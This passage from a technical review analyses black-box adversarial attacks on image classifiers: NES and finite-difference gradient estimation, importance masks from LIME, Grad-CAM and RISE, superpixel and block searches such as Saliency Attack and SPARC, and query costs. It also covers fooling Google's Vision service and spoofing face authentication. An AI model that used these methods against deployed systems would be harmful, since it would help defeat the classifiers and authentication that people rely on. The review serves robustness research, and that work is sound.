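where eᵢ is a list with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Repeating this for every value in the mask gives an accurate gradient, but a single gradient takes 150,528 queries if the mask covers half of a 224-by-224 colour picture.

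Nudging several values together reduces the number of queries. Xiang and colleagues use random groups of 20, which would reduce the total in this example to about 7,500. Each measurement then gives the group's combined effect, and all the values in the group move in the same direction. If four values have derivatives of 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.1, moving each one the right way changes f by 1.0 per unit of change. Moving them together changes it by only 0.2, because two of them move the wrong way.

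Panebianco and colleagues sample individual values instead and blur the estimates, which gives each unsampled value a mixture of its neighbours' derivatives. They also nudge each value in only one direction and compare the result with the score they already have, which takes one query per value instead of two. The blurring works only to the extent that neighbouring pixels have similar derivatives. It also produces a coarser perturbation, which they think is why their adversarial examples survived JPEG compression better than those from three rival attacks. After compression, 89% of their examples lost less than 0.3 of the model's confidence in the target class, compared with 27% for the best rival.

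Finite differences require only the probability of the original label, so they work with the limited access that Xiang and colleagues assume. If another label becomes the top prediction during the estimation, the attacker can no longer see the original label's probability but has already found an adversarial example.

### Averaging over random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once. The attacker draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, each a list of independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker then tests the picture a short way along each direction and the same distance the opposite way. The estimate is

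g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σₖ [f(x + σuₖ) − f(x − σuₖ)] uₖ,

where σ is the size of the noise. Directions that raise f count positively, directions that lower it count negatively, and a larger change in f gives more weight.

Suppose f depends on two values with true derivatives 3 and 1. Along the direction (1, −1), f rises by 2 per unit, which contributes 2 × (1, −1) = (2, −2). Along (1, 1), it rises by 4, which contributes (4, 4). Their average is (3, 1), the true gradient. The result is exact because the two directions are at right angles. Random directions give an approximation that improves as n grows.

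*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) introduced this form of NES to attack classifiers with few queries. Strictly, NES estimates the gradient of f averaged over nearby noisy pictures, which is close to the gradient of f itself when σ is small. Testing each direction both ways cancels the part of f that doesn't change. With only one-way tests, an f of around 0.9 would give every random direction a weight of around 0.9, and the small differences that reveal the gradient would be hard to detect.

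With a limited number of queries, the estimate is very rough. If the model is close to linear near the picture, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about

√(n / (n + d + 1)),

where d is the number of values that receive noise. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. With 50 directions, or 100 queries, it is about 0.018 for a whole 224-by-224 colour picture, 0.026 for half of it and 0.058 for a tenth. To keep the accuracy the same, the number of queries has to grow roughly in proportion to the area of the mask.

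Even such rough estimates can be enough, because each step makes a little progress and the errors partly cancel over many steps. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, Ilyas and colleagues made Inception-v3 return a randomly chosen wrong label 99.2% of the time, without changing any value by more than 0.05. The attack took a median of 11,550 queries, whereas finite differences would take 536,406 queries to compute a single gradient at Inception-v3's input size. Their attack covered the whole picture, so these results show how well the estimator works but not the effect of adding a mask.

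Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of area directly by adding noise to random rectangular blocks and comparing the estimated gradient with the true one. The cosine similarity was 14.8% when each block covered half the picture and 38.5% when it covered a tenth, an improvement by a factor of 2.6. The formula above predicts a factor of about √5, or 2.2, if each value receives noise equally often.

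However, the tester needs more blocks to estimate the whole gradient when each block is smaller. Their proof that blocks reduce random error assumes that every value receives noise as often as before, which takes ten times as many queries if a block covers a tenth of the picture. An attacker with a fixed mask doesn't need these extra queries, because they never have to estimate the gradient outside the mask. The blocks in their test were random, so the test doesn't show how well the method works inside regions chosen by an explanation.

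Label-only access makes both methods harder to use, because a small nudge almost never changes the winning label and so nearly every difference is zero. Ilyas and colleagues get around this by adding random noise to the picture many times and averaging how high the target label ranks, which gives a score that can rise gradually. Their success rate was 90% on 100 pictures, but the median number of queries rose to 2.7 million, so the 1,000 queries for a default LIME map add very little.

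Zhang and colleagues instead score each returned label by its distance from the true one in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. With at most 10,000 queries per picture, they fooled Google's Vision service on 41 of 50 pictures at the largest perturbation they allowed, while the best rival attack fooled it on 32. At the smallest perturbation, the figures were 25 and 14. WordNet distance changes only when the label does, so this approach depends on labels changing often enough under noise to reveal a direction.

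### The masked step

Once the attacker has an estimate, the usual update for an untargeted attack is

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − η · M ⊙ sign(gₜ)),

where η is the step size and sign(g) is 1, 0 or −1 for each value. The step lowers the probability of the original label by moving every value in the mask by η. The clip function keeps the picture within ε of the original and all values between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack, f is the probability of the target label and the minus becomes a plus.

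Taking the sign discards the size of each derivative, so the attacker needs to know only which way to move each value. But many of the signs are wrong when the gradient estimate is rough. For a value with a small derivative, the estimated sign is little better than chance, so the steps on that value nearly cancel out over time.

This makes a mask more useful with estimated gradients than with exact ones. In the earlier example, where derivatives were three times as large in one quarter of the picture as elsewhere, the mask contains three quarters of the sum of squared derivatives. With an exact gradient, the masked attack needed changes twice as strong as the unmasked attack, and its L2 size was no smaller. With a rough NES estimate and the same number of queries, it needs changes only about 15% stronger, and its L2 size is about 42% smaller. This calculation assumes a nearly linear model,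 far fewer directions than values, and a mask that covers the area with the largest derivatives. LIME doesn't guarantee such a mask, since it measures the effect of removing a region rather than changing it slightly.

The attacker can apply the mask to the random noise as well as to the step, by replacing each u with M ⊙ u. If the noise covers the whole picture, changes outside the mask also affect f and make the estimate inside less accurate. When the mask contains half of the sum of squared derivatives, using unmasked noise doubles the number of queries needed for the same accuracy. With finite differences, the attacker saves queries more directly, by skipping the values outside the mask.

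ECLIPSE uses its mask only to decide which values to sample. It keeps earlier estimates in memory and uses them in every later step. Since it starts with the whole picture, its perturbation can extend outside the current mask. An attack that uses an importance map therefore doesn't necessarily produce a localised perturbation.

### LIME-Attack

LIME-Attack, published in 2024, uses LIME to find the regions that matter to the target model and NES to estimate the gradient. It then feeds the estimate into two adapted white-box methods and adds the resulting perturbation only inside LIME's regions. The attacker doesn't need a reference model.

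The abstract reports a high success rate on several common networks, with perturbations 10–30% smaller than those of the comparison methods, but it doesn't specify how size is measured. If the measure is L2, the mask alone could account for the result. If each value inside the mask changes by the same amount as in a full-image perturbation, a mask covering 81% of the image reduces L2 by 10%, and one covering 49% reduces it by 30%. A reduction in L∞ would be more surprising and would have to come from a better search, because a mask can't lower the smallest L∞ change needed to fool a model.

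Part of the gain could also come from NES or the adapted white-box methods. Testing LIME's contribution would require running the same attack, with the same number of queries, on the whole image and inside a random mask equal in area to the LIME region. The query count would have to include those used to produce the LIME map.

### Taking the mask from a reference model

Xiang and colleagues use their reference model twice, first to compute the map with Grad-CAM and then to give the attack a head start.

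Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of a network, which produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records where in the picture a certain visual pattern occurs. Write A_b for feature map number b and F for the network's output for the original label. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, the average derivative of F with respect to the values in the grid:

w_b = mean of ∂F/∂A_b over all positions in the grid.

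The importance map is the weighted sum of the grids, with negative totals set to zero:

map = max(0, Σ_b w_b A_b).

In VGG16, the reference model in most of the tests, each grid has 14 by 14 cells. Grad-CAM enlarges the resulting map to the size of the picture, so the mask has a coarse outline. Computing the map takes one forward and one backward pass through the reference model.

With the mask fixed, the attack takes up to five white-box sign steps on the reference model, changing only pixels inside the mask. After each step it sends the picture to the target model and stops if the label has changed. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so some pictures need only a few queries. If all five steps fail, the attack continues from the altered picture, which is assumed to be closer to a change of label than the original. It then estimates the target's gradient inside the mask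 by finite differences and takes up to ten more steps. A second version uses random search for this stage.

Xiang and colleagues tested the attack on 410 pictures of animals, vehicles and traffic signs collected through Google. On ResNet50, the head start raised the success rate of the masked gradient attack from 98.04% to 99.51% and more than halved the average number of queries. On Inception-v3, the rate rose from 99.02% to 99.76%, but the pictures looked worse. The reference model, VGG16, takes smaller pictures than Inception-v3, so the attack had to shrink each picture and enlarge it again, which added distortion. A reference model with the same input size as the target avoids this.

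### Why maps carry over between models

The method depends on the two networks relying on similar parts of the picture. Xiang and colleagues attribute this similarity to the task, because networks that learn to name objects have to find the same objects. They point to earlier work in which class activation maps located objects even though the networks had learned only from labels, without outlines. Two networks can produce maps centred on the same dog even if their weights and architectures differ.

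Their direct evidence is a side-by-side display of Grad-CAM maps from VGG16, VGG19, ResNet50 and Inception-v3, but they don't report a measure of the overlap. Panebianco and colleagues also show maps of a cat from their reference and target models that look similar. Attacks inside the borrowed mask did better than attacks in control areas, which supports the idea indirectly.

The explanation suggests that transfer should fail when the target relies on an unusual shortcut, such as the snow in the wolf pictures. There is no reason to expect a reference model trained on other pictures to share that shortcut, though a map of the target itself could reveal it. Using the reference model's map to save queries is therefore riskiest when the target has unusual weaknesses.

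Xiang and colleagues also tested what happens when the reference model is poor. They trained a target model to tell dogs from cats, and it reached an accuracy of 92.2%. They also trained four reference models on increasingly large sets of pictures, then attacked the target with 100 pictures, using the random-search version.

| Training pictures per class | Accuracy of the reference model | Success rate of the attack |
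|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57.4% | 79% |
| 100 | 77.2% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86.4% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 88.6% | 100% |

Random search over the whole picture, without a reference model, succeeded 99% of the time. The weakest reference model, which was little better than guessing, therefore made the attack worse, but one with 77.2% accuracy lowered the success rate by only one percentage point and more than halved the number of queries.

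The reference model supplied both the mask and the starting point, so the test doesn't separate their effects. The mask seems the more likely cause of the failures, since later steps can undo a bad starting point but can't change pixels outside the mask. Grad-CAM's weights depend on the network's final layers, which 50 pictures per class would barely have trained.

It was also an easy test of transfer. The target was an adapted VGG19 and the reference models were adapted VGG16s, which have a closely related architecture. There were only two classes, and the object that matters is nearly always the animal. The results show that a reference model can be much less accurate than the target and still be useful, but we can't assume that 77% accuracy is enough for other tasks.

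### Explaining a substitute for the target

An attacker without a suitable reference model can train one on the target's answers. Garcia, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Black-Box Attacks Against Model-based Authentication*, did this to attack face authentication and used LIME to explain the substitute model. The system returned only "yes" or "no", and the attacker had no picture of the victim. The attacker aimed to alter a picture of their own face, with no strict limit on the size of the change, until the system accepted it as any one of 15 registered users whose names the attacker knew.

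The attacker first submits their own pictures and distorts them until the system stops recognising them. This produces equal numbers of accepted and rejected pictures, which the attacker uses to train a small substitute model. LIME then ranks the features that contribute most to the substitute's rejections. The attacker gives the top features new values from the ranges that LIME associates with acceptance, and submits the result under the name of a randomly chosen user. If the system rejects it, the attacker tries again.

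LIME can run as often as needed without adding queries to the target model, because it queries only the substitute. However, it explains the substitute's errors along with its correct answers. Garcia and colleagues report that the accuracy of a shallow network used as the substitute ranged from 30% to 80%, depending on the training data.

They tried two kinds of features, the pixels themselves and a compressed description of the face. The description came from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that reduces a picture to a short list of numbers and can rebuild a similar picture from it. The table gives the share of attackers who got in as someone else, for each of the three classifiers used in the authentication system.

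| Classifier | Pixels, without LIME | Pixels, with LIME | Compressed, without LIME | Compressed, with LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 40% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| Random forest | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Neural network | 60% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

With pixels, LIME doubled the success rate on one classifier and raised it by 27 percentage points on another. It made almost no difference with compressed features. The success rate there rose from 87% to 93%, which is one more successful attacker if the group had 15, as the percentages suggest. The average number of queries was also similar with and without LIME.

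Garcia and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to LIME having less information. The compressed list is at most about a tenth as long as the list of pixels. Their test on a system that identifies computers by the timing of their USB connections fits this explanation, since it also had few features. The success rate in that test fell from 71% to 57% with LIME, although this was a difference of one computer out of seven.

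Two other explanations are possible. One is that the attack on compressed features already succeeded 87% of the time without LIME, which left little room for improvement. The other is that a compressed feature has no fixed place in the picture. When Garcia and colleagues changed the feature that LIME ranked highest, the system's answer flipped from "yes" to "no", but the rebuilt face had a different skin tone and mouth. Selecting a few compressed features therefore limits the number of variables that change but does not confine the change to one region of the image.

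The pattern didn't hold in every test. When the defender had trained the neural network to recognise noise and computer-generated faces, LIME raised the success rate on compressed features from 53% to 93%. With the support vector machine and the same defence, it lowered the rate from 33% to 20%. The results show that an explanation of a substitute can help, but each test had too few attackers to establish a general rule about which features it helps with.

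## Searching over superpixels and blocks without gradients

With score-based access, an attacker can search for a perturbation without estimating a gradient. They brighten or darken a whole patch of pixels, query the model, and keep the change if it moves the model closer to a wrong label. A common measure of progress is the margin, the original label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The label changes when the margin falls below zero.

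### Treating a patch as one variable

Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, simplified the search by allowing only two changes to each value, +ε and −ε. If the model is approximately linear around the image, the best perturbation under an L∞ limit changes every value as far as the limit allows, so smaller changes don't need testing. PGD allows any change within the limit, but when they ran it to convergence, most of the changes were at one of the two extremes.

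A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so even two options per value give 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ combinations. If the attacker divides the picture into 60 superpixels and changes all the pixels in a superpixel together, separately for each colour channel, only 180 variables remain. Testing them one at a time takes 180 queries, plus one for the starting point.

Testing variables one at a time can mislead if they interact. Moon and colleagues give an example with two pixels where flipping either one alone raises the attacker's score by 0.57, but flipping the second after the first raises it by another 1.43. Their attack saves queries by assuming that a flip rarely becomes more useful as other flips accumulate. This assumption is false in general, but on 100 small images their search reached slightly better scores than white-box PGD.

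As with grouped finite differences, changing pixels together weakens the effect when their derivatives have different signs. If the signs in a 32-by-32 block were unrelated, changing the whole block together would achieve only about 1/32 of the possible effect. In real networks, neighbouring derivatives have the same sign often enough to make coarse blocks useful. Moon and colleagues start with 32-by-32 blocks and split each one into four after a round of flips, and most of their attacks succeed before the blocks become very small.

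Uniform patches have visible edges, too. *EvoBA* (2021) describes the grid-like patterns that a tile-based attack leaves on pictures. Superpixels follow the picture's edges, which should make the pattern less obvious. In *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2020) applied the same change throughout each superpixel of the salient object, and found that these smoother perturbations survived defences based on image processing much better than pixel-by-pixel noise. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports that using more superpixels makes an attack more effective but less robust.

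### Saliency Attack

Saliency Attack, by Dai and colleagues, combines a mask with blocks that shrink during the search. It works as follows:

1. Run a salient-object detector on the picture. The detector gives each pixel a score from 0 to 1, and the mask includes every pixel that scores at least 0.1.
2. Resize the picture to 256 by 256 pixels, divide it into blocks of 16 by 16, and discard the parts outside the mask.
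3. Test each block at +ε and at −ε, with ε = 0.05, and note which sign lowers the margin more.
4. Apply the best change found and split that block into four.
5. Reverse the sign in each quarter separately. If the best reversal lowers the margin further, keep it and split that quarter in the same way.
6. When no reversal helps or the blocks reach one pixel, backtrack to the previous level and try the next-best block.
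7. If the label still hasn't changed, halve the starting block size and repeat.

Suppose brightening a block lowers the margin by 0.8, with its quarters contributing 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.2. Darkening the last quarter instead raises the total reduction to 1.2. Splitting the block therefore recovers some of the effect that the attack loses by changing all the pixels in the same direction.

The backtracking step in the attack's published pseudocode compares the next-best block's original score with the current best score. The current best score is always at least as good, so the block could never pass. A working reimplementation has to test the block again on top of the changes already made.

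Step 5 reverses changes but never restores a pixel to its original value. The perturbation stays small because the attack stops as soon as the label changes, usually after altering a few blocks. With up to 10,000 queries per picture, the attack changed an average of 3.4% of the pixels, about the area of nine starting blocks. It succeeded on 92.4% of 10,000 ImageNet pictures against Inception-v3, compared with 98.5% for the attack by Moon and colleagues, which changes the whole picture.

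Dai and colleagues also tested a simpler greedy search inside the same mask, with one block size at a time:

| Block width | Success rate | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 20.6% | 12.8% |
| 64 pixels | 37.4% | 10.2% |
| 32 pixels | 56.0% | 4.7% |
| 16 pixels | 35.4% | 0.8% |

With the largest blocks, the search had only four positions to choose from and ran out of useful moves after an average of 57 queries. The smallest blocks produced much smaller perturbations, but there were probably too many of them to test within the query limit. Saliency Attack avoids choosing a single block size, and its success rate was 93.6% on an equally large sample.

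Saliency Attack gets its mask from a salient-object detector that uses only the image, so the mask doesn't explain the target model. The attack first uses the target's outputs at step 3, and the resulting ranking of blocks does describe the model. It shows how much the margin changes when each block is altered slightly, which is closer to what an attacker needs than LIME's measurement of the effect of removing a region. But the ranking can't reveal sensitive areas outside the mask, because the attack never tests them.

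*Consistency Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black Box Adversarial Attacks in Low Dimensional Spaces* (2021) instead derives its map of sensitive blocks from queries to the target model. The attack changes blocks at random and uses the target's outputs both to build a surrogate model and to estimate which blocks are sensitive. It then refines the perturbation in those blocks.

### Superpixel Attack

Square blocks can cut across objects and mix areas of very different colour. In *Superpixel Attack*, Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2023) tested whether areas that follow the image's colours work better. They attacked a ResNet-18 with one search method and varied only the shapes of the areas, from equal squares to scattered clusters of similar colour. The attack succeeded most often with areas that were both compact and uniform in colour. One plausible reason is that such an area usually belongs to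 a single surface, so the derivatives at its pixels are more likely to agree.

The attack starts by adding ε to every value in the image. It then repeatedly picks an area at random, reverses the sign of the perturbation there, and keeps the change unless it makes the margin worse. Each area is a SLIC superpixel in one colour channel. The attack asks SLIC for at most 4 superpixels, then 16, 64, 256 and so on, moving to the next level after trying every area once. If SLIC returns the full number each time, 1,000 steps are almost enough to finish the level with 256 superpixels.

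Superpixel Attack uses superpixels but has no importance map or mask. Every perturbation value starts at the limit and stays there, apart from clipping, so the perturbation covers the whole image. The results show whether superpixels are good units for a search, but not whether an attack should be confined to a few of them.

Oe and colleagues compared Superpixel Attack with four other black-box attacks on 19 ImageNet models, most of which had defences against adversarial examples, using 5,000 images and an L∞ limit of 4/255. After 1,000 steps, Superpixel Attack beat the best of the other attacks on every model, by 1.28 to 3.34 percentage points and 2.10 on average. After 100 steps, its average lead was 1.65 points, but it trailed the best alternative by 2.52 points on an undefended ResNet-50. Starting with coarse superpixels may work poorly against a model that other methods can fool quickly.

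The gain is small but consistent. It comes from one random seed, and the competing attacks used different search methods as well as different shapes, so the superpixels may not account for all of it. The success rates include images that the models misclassified before the attack, which makes them higher than rates calculated only on correctly classified images.

### SPARC

SPARC, by Ho and colleagues, restricts the search to superpixels that are important to the target model's prediction. It segments the image with QuickShift and scores the superpixels with the RISE variant described earlier. Its mask therefore comes from an explanation of the target model, unlike the mask in Saliency Attack.

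In an untargeted attack, SPARC spends a fixed budget of change, with more for the superpixels that matter more. If superpixel k has nₖ pixels and a share wₖ of the total importance, each of its pixels changes by

δₖ = B₁wₖ / nₖ,

where B₁ = 20 limits the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. SPARC applies the changes in groups, starting with the most important superpixels, and stops when the label changes. A group contains 5% of the superpixels or two of them, whichever is more, so it has three in a picture with 60. If this phase fails, SPARC makes stronger changes to the top 5% of superpixels, under an L2 limit of 20.

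The formula sets only the amount of change, and Ho and colleagues don't explain how SPARC decides whether to brighten or darken a superpixel.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first phase makes very faint changes. With 60 superpixels in a 299-by-299 image, each has about 1,490 pixels. The pixels in a superpixel with 10% of the importance would change by only 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step an 8-bit image can store. Even if the whole budget went to a single superpixel, the L2 size of the change would be at most about 0.9, while the reported average is 2.62. Either the stronger second phase produced much of the perturbation or the code scales the changes differently from the formula.

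On 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 classified correctly, SPARC had an untargeted success rate of 99.6%. Ho and colleagues list 87.5% for Saliency Attack, 87.2% for Superpixel Attack and 67.4% for the attack by Dong and colleagues, but don't say whether they reran these attacks under the same conditions. The Superpixel Attack figure may come from Oe and colleagues, who reported almost the same rate, 87.28%, on a different network, ResNet-50. SPARC's 12-point lead over Saliency Attack is therefore not reliable evidence that its map is better. Dong and colleagues' method is also awkward to compare with SPARC, because it is a white-box attack designed to survive defences.

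Ho and colleagues also compared SPARC with attacks that don't use superpixels. SimBA changes one coordinate at a time, Square Attack changes random squares, and BABIES-DCT adds wave patterns across the picture. EigenBA doesn't use a regional mask either.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Untargeted L2 | Targeted success | Targeted L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 99.6% | 2.62 | 65.7% | 0.48 |
| Moon and colleagues | 96.5% | 3.96 | 63.4% | 8.42 |
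| SimBA | 99.0% | 3.96 | 74.4% | 8.42 |
| EigenBA | 98.6% | 3.62 | 80.6% | 7.93 |
| Square Attack | 92.9% | 5.0 | 78.0% | 3.0 |
| BABIES-DCT | 87.9% | 5.0 | 99.2% | 12.0 |

SPARC had the highest untargeted success rate and the smallest perturbations. In the targeted test, it succeeded on 65.7% of pictures, while BABIES-DCT succeeded on 99.2% with perturbations about 25 times as large in L2. The round L2 values for BABIES-DCT and Square Attack suggest that these attacks used up a preset L2 limit, and that the limit differed between methods. A fair comparison would give every method the same limit, or plot success rate against L2 for each one.

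The success rate depends heavily on the limits on queries and perturbation size. Moon and colleagues reported a targeted success rate of 99.9% for their own attack on the same network, compared with the 63.4% in the table. They allowed up to 100,000 queries and changed every value by up to 0.05, which gives an L2 of up to about 26 on an image of this size.

SPARC's targeted L2 is also surprisingly low. A targeted attack normally needs a larger change than an untargeted one, and this was true of four of the five rival attacks, but SPARC's average L2 fell from 2.62 untargeted to 0.48 targeted. Ho and colleagues don't explain the drop.

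### Why targeted attacks strain a regional restriction

An untargeted attack usually has a smaller score gap to close than a targeted one, because the runner-up to the original label is often a similar class. Suppose changing the whole picture by ε could move the scores by 10 points in the attacker's favour, and half of that change comes from pixels inside the mask. The attacker can then gain at most 5 points by changing only those pixels, which is enough to overtake a runner-up 3 points behind the original label but not a target label 8 points behind. No search method can close the 8-point gap without a bigger mask or a larger ε.

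The mask may also be in the wrong place. An importance map for the original label shows which regions support that label, while a targeted attack has to create evidence for another one. An attacker who wants the snow classifier described earlier to output "wolf" needs something that resembles snow, but a mask around the husky leaves out the background, where snow would normally appear.

*Guessing Smart* (2018) uses a mask that takes the target class into account. It builds on the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture of the target class and gradually moves it towards the original picture while keeping the target label. The mask is the absolute difference between the two pictures at each pixel,

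M = |x_adv − x|,

so the attack takes larger steps where they differ and leaves matching areas almost alone. If the two photographs have different backgrounds, the mask covers much of the background. *Guessing Smart* reports a significant gain in efficiency from the mask.

In its targeted mode, SPARC also subtracts the original picture from each of several pictures of the target class and keeps the differences, along with their negatives, as candidate directions. It adds more candidates when progress stalls and removes the ones it hasn't used. The differences give the search information about the target class that an importance map for the original label lacks.

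Uniform patches make the task even harder because they can't reproduce the fine texture that may distinguish the target class. Ho and colleagues attribute their lower success rate to a harder optimisation problem over superpixels. But Moon and colleagues reached 99.9% by starting with coarse blocks across the whole picture and splitting them when necessary, so starting with patches does not in itself prevent a high success rate.

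SPARC's limits could explain some of its failures. Its targeted search stops when the perturbation reaches an L1 size of 100 or an L2 size of 20, or after 20,000 queries or 100 rounds. An average L2 size of 0.48 is far below the limit of 20, but a uniform change with an L2 size of 0.48 reaches the L1 limit once it covers about 43,000 values, or 16% of the image. A tester could measure how much the regional restriction contributes to the failures by running the same targeted attack with all the superpixels available and the other limits unchanged.

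### Changing the region during the search

With a fixed mask, the attacker must choose a region before knowing how strong the changes inside it must be. *Sensitive region-aware black-box adversarial attacks* (2023) introduced Sensitive Region-Aware Attack, which adjusts both the region and the strength of the changes during the search. It first makes a sensitivity map, then improves the selection of regions with an evolution strategy, which randomly varies a candidate, keeps the better variations, and varies those again. The attack also adjusts the number of changed pixels and the maximum change per value, so it can enlarge the region or strengthen the changes if a small region isn't enough.

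The method is a plug-in framework that needs the model's scores but not its gradients. Its success rate was 96.43% on ImageNet with less than 20% of the pixels changed, and 100% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, with 30% changed. Saliency Attack changed far fewer pixels, but pixel counts don't measure how strongly each attack changed them.

*SeRI* refines regions with label-only access. It starts with a perturbation and makes two versions, one stronger in the selected region and one weaker there. Comparing where the two versions cross the model's decision boundary shows how sensitive the region is. It then splits the region and repeats the test on the smaller parts. It gives each pixel a continuous score, and it improved existing label-only attacks in targeted and untargeted tests.

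### Choosing between block search and gradient estimation

With a tight query limit and an L∞ constraint, block search is usually the better starting point. Moon and colleagues compared their method with NES on 10,000 ImageNet images, with up to 10,000 queries per image. At ε = 0.05, block search succeeded on 98.5% and NES on 80.3%. At ε = 0.01, the rates were 81.3% and 48.2%. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial examples, block search reached 48.0% and NES 29.5%. A 20-step white-box PGD attack reached 47.2% on the same model, slightly below block search.

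Much of this advantage comes from grouping pixels, which gradient estimators can also do. For a linear model with unrelated neighbouring derivatives, 1,000 queries on a 224-by-224 colour image would achieve about 8% of the maximum possible effect with blocks and 6% with NES. The gap grows when neighbouring derivatives agree. A gradient method called Bandits uses that agreement and reuses information from earlier steps. It reached 94.9% at ε = 0.05, closing most of the gap between NES and block search.

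Block search is also easier to set up than NES. The version by Moon and colleagues has one main setting, the initial block size, and its success rate stayed high at widths of 32, 64 and 128 pixels. NES needs a noise size, a number of directions and a step size, and Moon and colleagues retuned these when they changed ε. A tester who skips this tuning could conclude that a model is robust when the attack failed because it was badly configured.

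Gradient estimation becomes more attractive when the mask is small or more queries are available. *Bias in Zeroth-Order Normal Estimation for Decision-Based Attacks* found that, with few label-only queries, the estimated direction is reliable for only a small set of important pixels, while random error dominates most of the others. A good mask removes many of those unreliable pixels before estimation begins. But a mask of five average superpixels still contains about 12,000 values, so an estimate from 100 NES queries would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.06 with the true gradient. If the attacker instead shifts each colour channel of each superpixel as a single block, there are only 15 variables, and testing both signs of each takes 30 queries. If those changes aren't enough, the attacker can split the superpixels or use the result as the starting point for NES.

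The choice also depends on how the tester measures the size of the perturbation. Pushing every value to +ε or −ε suits an L∞ limit but gives the largest L2 size that limit allows. For a small L2 size, a gradient estimate helps because it shows which values deserve larger changes, unless the attack keeps only the sign. For an L0 limit, *Sparse-RS* (2020) recommends random search, because choosing which few pixels to change is a combinatorial problem that even white-box gradient methods handle poorly.

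## Counting queries, including those spent on the explanation

An attacker who uses an explanation has to pay for it as well as for the search it guides. The full cost is

total queries = queries for the map + queries for the search.

A map saves queries only if it takes fewer than the mask removes from the search.

### When a map pays for itself

Xiang and colleagues ran gradient estimation and random search with and without a mask, so their results show how many queries a map could use before it cancels out the queries it saves. They made their own maps with a reference model, which took no queries to the target. The last column of the table adds 1,000 queries for a default LIME map, as if the attacker had no reference model. These totals are hypothetical and assume that a LIME mask would shorten the search as much as theirs did.

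| Target and search | Whole picture | Inside the mask | Saving | Masked total with a LIME map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, gradient estimation | 35,770 | 19,124 | 16,646 | 20,124 |
| Inception-v3, gradient estimation | 65,189 | 18,186 | 47,003 | 19,186 |
| ResNet50, random search | 452 | 405 | 47 | 1,405 |
| Inception-v3, random search | 895 | 716 | 179 | 1,716 |

With gradient estimation, the LIME map would save about 17 times as many queries as it uses on ResNet50, and 47 times as many on Inception-v3. With random search, it would use about 21 times as many queries as it saves on ResNet50, and nearly six times as many on Inception-v3. On ResNet50, even a perfect mask couldn't make up for the map's 1,000 queries, because random search over the whole picture used only 452 on average.

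The two kinds of search differ so much because a gradient step takes far more queries than a round of random search. With pixel values handled in groups of 20, one finite-difference gradient of a 224-by-224 colour picture takes about 15,000 queries, so leaving out a tenth of the picture saves 1,500 queries per step. Random search tests 50 candidates per round, so a saving of 47 queries is less than one round.

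A mask can save queries even if the search then needs more steps. For one picture, gradient estimation on ResNet50 took 45,170 queries without a mask and 17,745 with one. Those totals are consistent with three steps over the whole picture without the mask, and four steps over about 30% of it with the mask.

A map that takes fewer queries is more likely to save more than it uses, though it may also choose a worse region and save less. Occlusion takes 61 queries for 60 superpixels, which is less than the saving in random search on Inception-v3 but more than the saving on ResNet50. Someone testing robustness can use one map for several attacks on the same picture. At the savings in the table, a 1,000-query map would take six random-search runs on Inception-v3, or 22 on ResNet50, to save at least as many queries as it used.

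The number of queries also depends on how strongly the search may change each pixel. The random searches in the table turned the chosen pixels white, which is easy to see but shortens the search. For one picture, a version with a head start from the reference model needed 311 queries at that strength and 1,943 when each step changed a value by only 10 out of 255. A mask could save more queries in a longer search, but if it still removed about a tenth of them, as it did on ResNet50, the saving would be only about 200.

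An attacker who has a reference model has little reason to spend queries on a LIME map. Random search with both the mask and the head start averaged 223 queries on ResNet50 and 280 on Inception-v3.

### What SPARC's 72 queries can contain

Ho and colleagues include the queries used to produce the map in SPARC's totals, which average 72 for untargeted attacks and 1,614 for targeted ones. Both are the lowest in their comparison. EigenBA came second with 383 and 2,730, and the attack by Moon and colleagues took 997 and 5,075.

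The SPARC paper doesn't state the number of random masks or link to any code, so readers can't tell how many of the 72 queries SPARC used for the map. The paper also mentions occlusion scoring, but hiding each of 60 superpixels in turn would leave only 11 queries for everything else, so SPARC probably relies on the random masks alone or divides images into fewer superpixels.

A map made from so few queries is noisy, as in the two-cat example with 50 masks, and may not save any queries. Ho and colleagues argue that changing the most important superpixels first reduces the number of steps, because the label changes before the attack has gone through them all. But they don't count the queries used to make the map. With 60 superpixels in groups of three, SPARC's first phase takes at most 20 steps in any order. If each step takes one query, a map that takes more than 20 queries uses more than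 it can save in that phase. The map could still help by making the perturbation smaller or by guiding the stronger second phase. Running SPARC with the superpixels in random order and the budget split equally among them would show whether the map helps.

### How averages can mislead

SPARC failed in 34.3% of its targeted attacks, and Ho and colleagues don't say whether the average of 1,614 queries includes those failures. If it does, SPARC used about 2,460 queries per success, and BABIES-DCT, which succeeded 99.2% of the time, used about 9,500. If the averages cover only successes and every failure used 20,000 queries, SPARC's limit, the ranking reverses, with about 12,100 queries per success for SPARC and 9,600 for BABIES-DCT. Some of SPARC's failures probably ended earlier, at its limits on perturbation size, so its true number of queries per success could be anywhere between 2,460 and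 12,100.

Xiang and colleagues' average query counts appear to leave out failed attacks. Their random search stops after 60 rounds of 50 candidates, so a failed attack uses about 3,000 queries. When they restricted the search to the area outside the mask, it failed on 38.7% of animal pictures. Those failures alone would add about 1,160 queries to an average over all pictures, but the reported average is 839.

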